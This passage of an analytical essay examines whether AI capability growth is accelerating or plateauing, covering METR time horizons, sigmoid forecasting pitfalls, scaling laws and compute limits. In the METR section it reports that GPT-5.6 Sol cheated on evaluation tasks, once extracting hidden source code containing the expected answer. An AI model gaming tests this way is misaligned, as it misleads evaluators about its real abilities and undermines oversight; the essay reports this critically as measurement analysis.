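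The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have trained their models less for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

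The agreement between three of the four measures is weak confirmation because all three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models on automatically graded attempts. FrontierMath also contributes to both the index and the mathematics score. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. Critics add that many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, so the index may have shifted towards what those models do well.

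The study also wasn't designed to detect a plateau. Five of the eight curves can only bend upwards when fitted to a rising measure. A marked slowdown before April 2026 would probably still have shown up, because those five curves would have predicted the later results badly.

### Where the tasks run out

The reliability of a time horizon depends on the longest tasks used to measure it. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None of the tasks would take longer than 30 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite "nearly saturated".

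Saturation flattens a benchmark score, but it might make a time horizon rise steeply. If a system passed all 228 tasks every time, the data would not show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. When a system passes nearly all the tasks, a few results can move the estimate by many hours.

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was already close enough to the limit for small choices to affect the estimate. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the model's horizon without the public tasks, and it dropped to about 7 hours. Nearly all of the drop came from removing a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

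Barry also changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and removing them has the opposite effect. The choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and Barry considers it a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

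The same problem affected earlier results. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) pointed out that the time horizons of frontier systems in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even unintentionally.

The 50% time horizon that METR (2026) estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how cheating is counted. When METR tested the model in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, and leaving out attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400).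 METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

Compared with the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, 11.3 hours would suggest that progress had stalled, while 270 hours would suggest that the horizon had grown more than twentyfold in four months. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading systems, because of OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model's risks, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

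The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly depends on a supply of hard benchmarks. If the top systems saturated all of them, the index could flatten too. Very new benchmarks are also a problem because nearly every system scores close to zero on them. The regression then has little data for estimating their difficulty, which Ho and colleagues think it tends to overestimate.

Both scales also cover a limited range of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applies METR's method to other tasks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons on these tasks also grew exponentially, but from different levels. In a later note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa says that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the systems see poorly. A plateau in software would therefore not show that there was a plateau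 in other kinds of work.

### Whether the units are even

Detecting a slowdown in progress, unlike detecting a stop, requires a scale with equal units. Floor numbers, for example, show which of two people is higher in a building. But if someone climbing the stairs starts to pass fewer floors per minute, they may have slowed down or reached floors with higher ceilings.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. This means that a task that takes a person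 half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes two minutes.

Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all twelve of the measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement was for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so using the flexible curve hardly changes recent estimates. The shape of the curve matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows what it looks like for tasks that take people weeks. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon will grow more slowly even if AI systems keep improving at the same rate, whereas another flat stretch would make the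 horizon increase sharply.

Critics object more broadly that the vertical axes of both charts rank AI systems but don't measure the distances between them. Epoch AI's formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. This follows from its use of a logistic curve. A different S-curve could fit the scores about as well but space the systems differently.

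The critics' argument is easiest to see when time horizons are measured in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If every hour represented the same amount of ability, the 7-hour gain between these successive versions would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is a little more than one doubling. That sounds more reasonable, but it doesn't show that every doubling represents the same amount of ability.

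The defenders reply that an uneven scale can still rank systems and predict what they will succeed at. Nguyen and Fithian's own results support this for METR's tasks. Across the whole suite, the time humans take on a task predicts AI success well. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to measure ability on this kind of software task well, even if the minutes and hours on its axis shouldn't be taken too literally.

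Kwa similarly argues that the long-run trend covers such a wide range of horizons that the doubling time is almost the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. An unusually easy set of tasks also raises the estimates for all systems, which affects the trend's slope much less than it affects any single system's horizon.

I find this reply convincing for software but not for work in general.

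Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried video-understanding tasks, how long a task took humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed at it. They add that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful work.

Uneven units are less of a problem for detecting a complete stop than for detecting a slowdown. If new systems could no longer beat their predecessors on fresh, harder tasks, the trend line would be flat on any scale that ranks systems correctly, even one with uneven units. But a claim that progress has slowed has to specify the unit. For example, if a time horizon rose from 12 hours to 24, 36 and 48 in successive half-years, it would grow by 12 hours each time, but the first doubling would take half a year and the second a full year.

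## Why a growth curve does not reveal its own ceiling

METR's time horizon was still rising when METR ran out of tasks long enough to measure it. Many people nevertheless expect AI progress to level off soon, because "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that accelerates at first, then slows and approaches an upper limit. Written out in steps, the argument is:

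1. AI capability, as measured by the time horizon, has grown exponentially.
2. No exponential growth goes on forever.
3. So the growth of AI capability will level off at some point.
4. So it will level off soon, before AI systems can do the work of human experts.

The third step is fairly safe, although growth can also end in a collapse. But the last step adds a date and a level that the earlier steps don't support. In 2019, when GPT-2 could manage only tasks that take people a few seconds, someone could have used the same reasoning to conclude that AI would never do a one-minute task.

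Forecasters often fit a sigmoid to the data so far to estimate when progress will stop and at what level. This is unreliable because the early part of a sigmoid usually contains very little information about the later part.

### The logistic curve

The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the growing quantity, y′ is the speed at which it grows, k is the initial growth rate and L is the limit. In an epidemic, y is the number of people who have caught the disease. The growth term, ky, makes growth proportional to current size, because the more people are infected, the more they infect. The damping term, 1 − y/L, is the share of people who have not caught the disease yet. It is close to 1 at the start, so early growth is almost exactly exponential, and it falls to 0 as y approaches L.

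The product of the two terms is largest when y = L/2. This is the inflection point, where growth changes from speeding up to slowing down. The ceiling of a logistic curve is therefore twice its height at the inflection point.

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and grow with k = 1, but one has a limit of 100 and the other 1,000. The last column shows an exponential with no limit.

| Time | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | No limit |
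|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 957 | 22,026 |

At time 2, a tenfold difference in the limit changes the curve's height by only about 6%. The forecaster doesn't know k either, which makes the problem worse. A curve with k = 0.97 and a limit of 1,000 stays within 1.5% of the first curve up to time 2, but reaches 252 at time 6, when the first has reached 80. Telling the two apart early would require extremely precise measurements, and METR's estimates for individual systems are often uncertain by a factor of two or more.

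In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook used a simulation to test whether a curve's limit can be estimated from its earlier points. He generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a limit of 1, added a little random noise, and had a standard program estimate the limit. He planned to repeat this a thousand times, but when all the points came from before the inflection point, the program failed to settle on an answer, and adding more points did not help. With data up to 88% of the limit, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. The noise was large compared with the earliest values, so cleaner data would have given better estimates. But even though the data came from a logistic curve, the estimates were good only once growth had nearly finished.

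### Perfect data can leave the limit unknown

Without noise, three points are enough to determine a logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that this requires knowing the curve is logistic. The logistic equation assumes that damping increases linearly as y grows, and many real processes don't work that way. Traffic on a new road, for example, may flow freely until the road is fairly full and then slow quickly.

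They therefore consider a different damping term:

y′ = k · min(1, 2 − 2y/L) · y

As long as y is below L/2, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so the damping term equals 1 and the curve is exponential. Once y passes L/2, the damping term falls, reaching 0 at L. With k = 1, a starting value of 1 and limits of 100 and 1,000, the two curves are identical until y reaches 50, just before time 4. By time 6, one has reached 98 and the other 403. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before the curves separate could not show which curve the data came from, or that there was a limit at all.

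Sandberg and colleagues also give a less artificial example, a simulation of two epidemics. In both, 10% of the population belongs to a small group and the rest to a large group. In one epidemic, 80% of the large group is immune. In the other, nobody in the large group is immune, but its members take ten days to become infectious after catching the disease. Case numbers are about the same in both for 18 days, then diverge sharply. Forecasters who saw only the first 18 days ought to make the same forecast for both, so they would be badly wrong about at least one.

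A forecaster can still get the limit from understanding the process behind the curve. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are in the population, and knowledge of how it spreads may give a tighter limit. Fitting the curve adds little in such cases until growth is well advanced.

### Why forecasts often put the turning point in the present

Fitted sigmoids also tend to underestimate the limit. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve each day as new cases arrived. Until the real inflection point, around day 20, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the day of the forecast. The estimated limit therefore tended towards twice the current number of cases, because a logistic curve is at half its limit at the inflection point. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound on the real limit, unless there is reason to think that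 damping sets in early.

Forecasts of "peak oil" show a similar pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have since repeatedly announced that the world peak was imminent, while production kept rising. Oil should be a favourable case for forecasting, because the data are plentiful and the amount in the ground is finite. But some of these forecasts did not come from fitting a sigmoid directly, so they are weaker evidence about the method than the simulation is.

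The COVID-19 pandemic gives more direct evidence. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 fitted a logistic model and predicted a peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues were writing, the real number was at least ten times as high. Later waves and government decisions account for some of the error. Sandberg and colleagues did not have a complete set of pandemic forecasts, so their examples don't show how often the method fails. They note that sigmoids fitted Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect, when the whole curve was available.

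### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani applied the method to AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). In February 2026, they fitted a sigmoid to updated data on the time horizons of Kwa and colleagues and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had said that it would be far in the future.

They used the 15 systems that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve was

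h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is a system's 50% time horizon, d is its release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. A program chose γ, δ₁ and δ₂ to make the average squared error in minutes as small as possible. Only three of the 15 systems came out after the fitted inflection point, so there was very little data on the part of the curve where growth slows. The inflection point was also within six months of the newest system, which is what Sandberg and colleagues' work would lead one to expect whether or not progress was slowing.

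Ge and colleagues did not rely only on this curve. They also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base capability is what a model can do without a long chain of working, and reasoning capability is what that working adds. The paper fits a separate sigmoid over time to each, counting reasoning only for models trained to reason. The fit put the inflection point for base capability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper came out. According to the paper, progress from larger models and more data was running out when reasoning models arrived and kept the overall trend going.

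Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several sigmoids can rise very fast for a long time and still level off. If n technologies each grow like eˣ, their product grows like eⁿˣ. Soon after one of them passes its inflection point, it adds almost nothing more, and the coefficient n in the exponent falls by about one. After the last inflection point, the product levels off. The proof assumes a fixed number of technologies, so growth can speed up again if a new one arrives, as it did when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is built into their model unless there are further breakthroughs.

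### Minutes and logarithms of minutes

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, in minutes squared. The last column shows the square root of that error, in minutes, which is roughly how far each curve is from the data.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
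| Two-part model with sigmoids | Results on individual tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | Results on individual tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The table reflects differences in fitting method as well as shape. The single sigmoid has clearly the lowest squared error in minutes, but it is also the only curve fitted to do well on that measure. The two-part exponential model was fitted differently. Setting γ₂ close to zero turns it into a simple exponential like METR's, so if the program had been minimising the error in minutes, the model could have done at least about as well as METR's curve. Instead, its squared error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison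 isn't fair.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to recent systems. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's original tasks, so a curve that misses it by 10% has a squared error of about 188. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds, a curve that puts it at 30 seconds is wrong by a factor of ten, but its squared error is only 0.2. If errors are measured in logarithms instead, the tenfold error counts for far more than the 10% error.

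Fitting the curve to the logarithms of time horizons seems better than fitting it to minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. An error of 14 minutes would be enormous for GPT-2 but is well within the uncertainty for GPT-5. Fitting in minutes therefore treats small differences among the latest systems as strong evidence about the shape of the whole curve. Someone who cares only about the next few months could reasonably give recent systems more weight, but would still need to allow for the uncertainty in those systems' horizons.

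The choice of scale also affects whether a logistic curve has an inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts nearly straight and flattens throughout, so it never changes from speeding up to slowing down. The ceiling is the better part of Ge and colleagues' curve to test because it exists on either scale.

### Comparing the ceiling with later systems

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single sigmoid, but it must be twice the curve's height on 6 June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve was still rising, so it must have been lower in June than in August. Allowing for a typical error of 5 minutes, its height in June was below about 2 hours 22 minutes, which puts the ceiling below about 4 hours 45 minutes. A rough reconstruction of the fit gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

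The next system METR measured was above that. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives METR's estimate on the original tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR added this result to its public chart on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but their 15 systems don't include Claude Opus 4.5.

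This one result is not enough to refute the curve, because the lower end of the interval is well below the ceiling. On the stricter 80% horizon, METR put Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 32. If METR had measured nothing after Opus 4.5, a defender of the sigmoid could reasonably have attributed the result to chance.

The later results come from METR's revised task suite, so comparing them with the ceiling requires a conversion. METR found that the revised suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Applying the larger increase, which favours the sigmoid, raises the ceiling from 3.5 hours to about 5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, or about 7 without the public tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June was 11.3 hours, even when METR counted all its cheating as failure.

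Each of these estimates is imprecise, but they are unlikely to all be so far too high that a ceiling of around five hours could still be right. The single sigmoid predicted too low a ceiling for time horizons, and this became clear within months.

The two-part model is harder to test. Ge and colleagues say its projections are similar to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's curve keeps accelerating and theirs levels off. Earlier results therefore can't show much about which curve is right. By July the leading systems were also near or beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, so testing the difference would probably require longer tasks.

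Ge and colleagues say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, that exponential growth remains plausible, and that the data alone can't rule out either possibility, so it would also be unfair to treat either curve as a confident prediction that failed. They also note that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to, that their model has more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that nobody has established that base and reasoning capabilities multiply. Epoch AI's study of acceleration, two months later, avoided the first problem.

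Ge and colleagues are less careful in their conclusion, where they describe AI progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though they repeat in the abstract that they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The evidence supports that aim much better than it supports the title.

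### Scott Alexander's reply and its weaknesses

The blogger Scott Alexander uses Ge and colleagues' curve as his leading example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He agrees that every exponential must end, but argues that it needn't end when someone happens to analyse it. His other examples are repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, and repeated forecasts that growth in solar installations was about to stall. He picked these forecasts because they failed, so they show that the mistake happens but not how common it is.

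Alexander says that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For someone who doesn't, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, one version of the rule gives

chance of lasting at least s more years = T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T is 7. The trend then has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years, and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years.

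This usefully corrects the assumption that a trend must be about to end, but the number depends heavily on the choice of T. As Alexander states the rule, T is the time since the trend last changed shape. If the current trend began with the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024, it was about 1.7 years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance of a change within two years is 2/3.7, or about 54%. That change could be another acceleration, so this isn't a 54% chance of a plateau. The rule can make the present rate of progress look either durable or fragile depending on the starting date, and it provides no way to choose that date.

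Critics also object that Lindy's Law suits things with no built-in expiry date, such as books, and would be a poor guide to how much longer a ninety-year-old will live. Exponential growth uses up resources faster and faster, so its age may suggest that its end is closer. The formula also assumes a particular distribution of lifetimes, and Alexander admits he doesn't know what that would mean for AI. A forecaster who knows something about AI's inputs has better evidence than the age of the trend. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. That forecast may be wrong, but its timing is based on spending rather than on the shape of the curve.

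The most serious objection is that long trends often depend on a series of new technologies, which need not keep arriving. In Alexander's own example of the airspeed record, propellers, jets and ramjets each improved, reached their limits and gave way to something faster, until the record reached about 3,500 km/h. Then nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology, and the record has stood ever since. A curve fitted to the earlier records could not have predicted this. Ge and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but nothing guarantees another one as large as reasoning.

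Alexander responds to a related objection, that reaching human-level AI would take a new paradigm, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He lists the main discoveries behind current language models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- multi-layer networks in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
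- reasoning in 2024

The last three gaps on this list are seven, five and two years, so the next discovery might come soon. But the later entries are arguably smaller steps than the earlier ones, and recent steps tend to look more important than they will in fifty years. We also can't tell from the list how many discoveries remain. Alexander is right to ask how new the next paradigm would have to be, but we can't answer that by counting past paradigms.

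Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach some worrying level. That is reasonable when they have offered only the slogan about sigmoids. But someone who claims that AI will reach it by a certain date has the same burden, because the same early data are compatible with ceilings above and below that level.

### What a good exponential fit leaves open

METR's exponential fits its data very well. Ge and colleagues report an R² of 0.98, meaning that the straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is right, but it undermines METR's claim that a logistic curve fits poorly,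 because one with a distant ceiling would fit the data about as well as an exponential. The exponential's good fit is therefore no evidence against such a ceiling.

Kwa and colleagues extend their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in what they call a naive extrapolation. Suppose instead that horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, and would double every 207 days without damping. At GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, growth would be 0.977 times the undamped rate, giving a doubling time of 212 days. At 12 hours, it would be 0.88 times that rate, giving a doubling time of 235 days. Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, so neither slowdown would have stood out from the noise, even though no system on this curve would ever reach a one-month horizon.

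The faster growth since 2024 doesn't rule out such a ceiling either. A new technology can speed up progress even when it is close to its own limit, as each new kind of engine did for the airspeed record.

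## Forecasting a limit from its causes: compute, data and the link to task performance

If past results don't show where progress will level off, a forecaster has to look at what produces the growth and what could slow it. For language models, that growth involves two steps. Developers use chips, electricity and text to train a model that predicts text well, and good prediction then has to lead to high scores on tasks. Researchers have a formula that works fairly well for the first step, but the second is much harder to predict, so it is hard to infer a limit on what AI systems can do from a limit on resources.

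### Scaling laws

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

A scaling law predicts the average loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

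L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. Researchers estimate A, B, α, β and E from the results of many training runs.

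Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, a quantity known as training compute. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text therefore requires a hundred times the compute. Suppose E is 1.7, α and β are both 0.3, and the other two terms start at 0.2 each, for a loss of 2.1. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, this hundredfold increase in compute halves both terms and lowers the loss to 1.9. Another hundredfold increase lowers it to 1.8, and a third to 1.75. Further increases bring the loss closer to 1.7, but it never reaches that value.

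### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on tasks

E is above zero because some text is impossible to predict perfectly. After "She was born in", several towns are plausible, so even the best possible predictor would often give the right one a low probability.

The answers to most test questions, by contrast, are predictable in principle. If a document contains a railway timetable, a question about it and the correct answer, the timetable and the question determine the answer. A perfect predictor would have almost no loss on that answer, so a model whose loss reached the floor would get such questions right. The floor doesn't limit models to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, either. Someone can publish a list of large numbers with their prime factors by choosing the factors first and multiplying them. To predict the factors from the number, a model would have to factor it, which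 is much harder than multiplying.

The average loss can also hide a large change in a single skill. Suppose that answers to timetable questions make up one token in 100,000, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/100,000, or 0.000045, which is too small to see on a chart of the loss.

The formula also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains from post-training or a better harness. A flattening loss would still matter, because it would mean that a major source of past improvement was running out. But it would not show at what level task performance would stop improving.

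### Predicting scores from compute

Some attempts to link loss to task scores have worked. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The overall trend was smooth, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

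Other scores seem to jump, sometimes because the test gives credit only when every step is right. If a task has ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes 0.1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model lacked the ability, when it was already getting half the steps right. Researchers disagree about how many jumps are caused by this kind of scoring and how many reflect real changes in how the model works.

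*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined results from earlier studies and found that, in most cases, task scores followed no predictable scaling law. As loss improved, scores sometimes fell, showed no trend or rose suddenly, and a law that held in one experimental setup could fail in another. Better measurement methods might fix this, according to the paper.

A more modest aim is to predict the best score that developers can get from a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. At each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted a sigmoid to these scores for models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

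On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models that fell under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, but on a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above it. Models using the same compute did better at mathematics a few months later, probably because post-training had improved. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the best attainable scores on a test of knowledge, but far below them in mathematics. A shortage of pre-training compute would therefore probably limit some abilities more than others.

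The four stable results are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they may seem. Each check tested whether the curve stayed the same over the next three months, and only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached. None of the checks tested its predictions for larger models.

### Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of the best models. Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two methods predict the score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general capability and then convert it into a benchmark score.

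They used two intermediate measures. One is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They predicted each measure with a straight line and converted it into a score with a sigmoid.

To test the methods, they divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

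| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute did whenever the forecast used an intermediate measure, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. But the date doesn't itself cause progress, and a forecast based on it assumes that developers will keep adding compute and improving algorithms as quickly as before, so it can't predict that either will slow down or stop. The sigmoid doesn't help, because Pimpale and colleagues set its upper limit at 100% for most benchmarks instead of estimating it. Their most accurate methods are therefore of little use for finding a limit.

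They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software. They made one forecast for a simple harness and another for the best publicly reported harnesses. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026 they predicted 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best, although their introduction gives 55% and 85%.

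The first forecast was much too low. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run in which the benchmark's own team tested every model with the same simple agent. The best model scored 76.8% and the tenth-best 70.0%. Pimpale and colleagues had used a different agent, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 20 points. Most of the top models used a long chain of reasoning, which Pimpale and colleagues had warned their method didn't account for. By 2026, models were doing some of the work that an elaborate harness had done a year earlier.

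The second forecast was slightly too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the best reported score in February as 80.9%, 4 to 6 points below the prediction. This error is smaller than the method's typical error in the earlier tests. The forecast may have come close partly by luck, since reasoning models raised scores while the faulty checks that OpenAI found in its audit lowered them.

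OpenAI also noted that progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only 6 points in six months. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a simple agent on 1 September, so the slowdown was not a lasting plateau in scores. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so this forecast was also right. But given what the audit found, a score that high may partly reflect memorised repairs, which makes it weaker evidence of a matching gain in programming ability.

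### What a shortage would imply

People who expect a slowdown usually point to a shortage of electricity, chips, training data or money, or to the cost of running the models. These constraints would have different effects, and only some of them imply a date or a level of performance at which progress would slow.

Electricity and chips limit how fast compute can grow. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years. If a lack of power stations or chip factories stretched the doubling time to eighteen months, the same increase would take ten years, but the loss in the example above would still fall from 2.1 to 1.9. A forecaster can therefore use supply to estimate when progress will slow, but not the level at which it will stop. Estimating that level would require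 a permanent cap on total compute, an assumption about how much better algorithms can become, and a reliable way to convert loss into task scores.

A shortage of training text does imply a level at which progress would stop, but only for loss. If developers ran out of new text at the start of the example, B/D^β would stay at 0.2, and the loss could never fall below 1.9, however large the model. A forecaster can also estimate when text will run out by comparing the stock of usable text with the amount each new model needs. But both the date and the level depend on what counts as data. Models' own graded attempts at problems can replace some human writing, mostly where a program can check the answers. A shortage of text might therefore slow progress in law or history before it slowed progress in mathematics.

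Funding constraints can at most help predict when progress will stall, not the level of performance at which it will stop, because investors who refuse to fund larger training runs may later change their minds. If a run costs a billion dollars and the cost doubles every year, a run will cost about a trillion dollars after ten years. At some point investors will refuse unless revenue has kept up. The forecast therefore depends on how useful the models turn out to be, which is partly what the forecaster was trying to predict.

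The cost of running a model, called inference cost, limits what people will use it for. A system might be able to do a job but cost more than the person who does it now. Inference cost therefore limits performance at a given price but not capability, and prices can change quickly. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test called Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Anyone who forecasts that inference costs will stop progress has to explain why such reductions will end. Inference cost can also affect training, because training a model on its own attempts requires running it many times.

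### Slowing from 2027, or AI research that makes up for it

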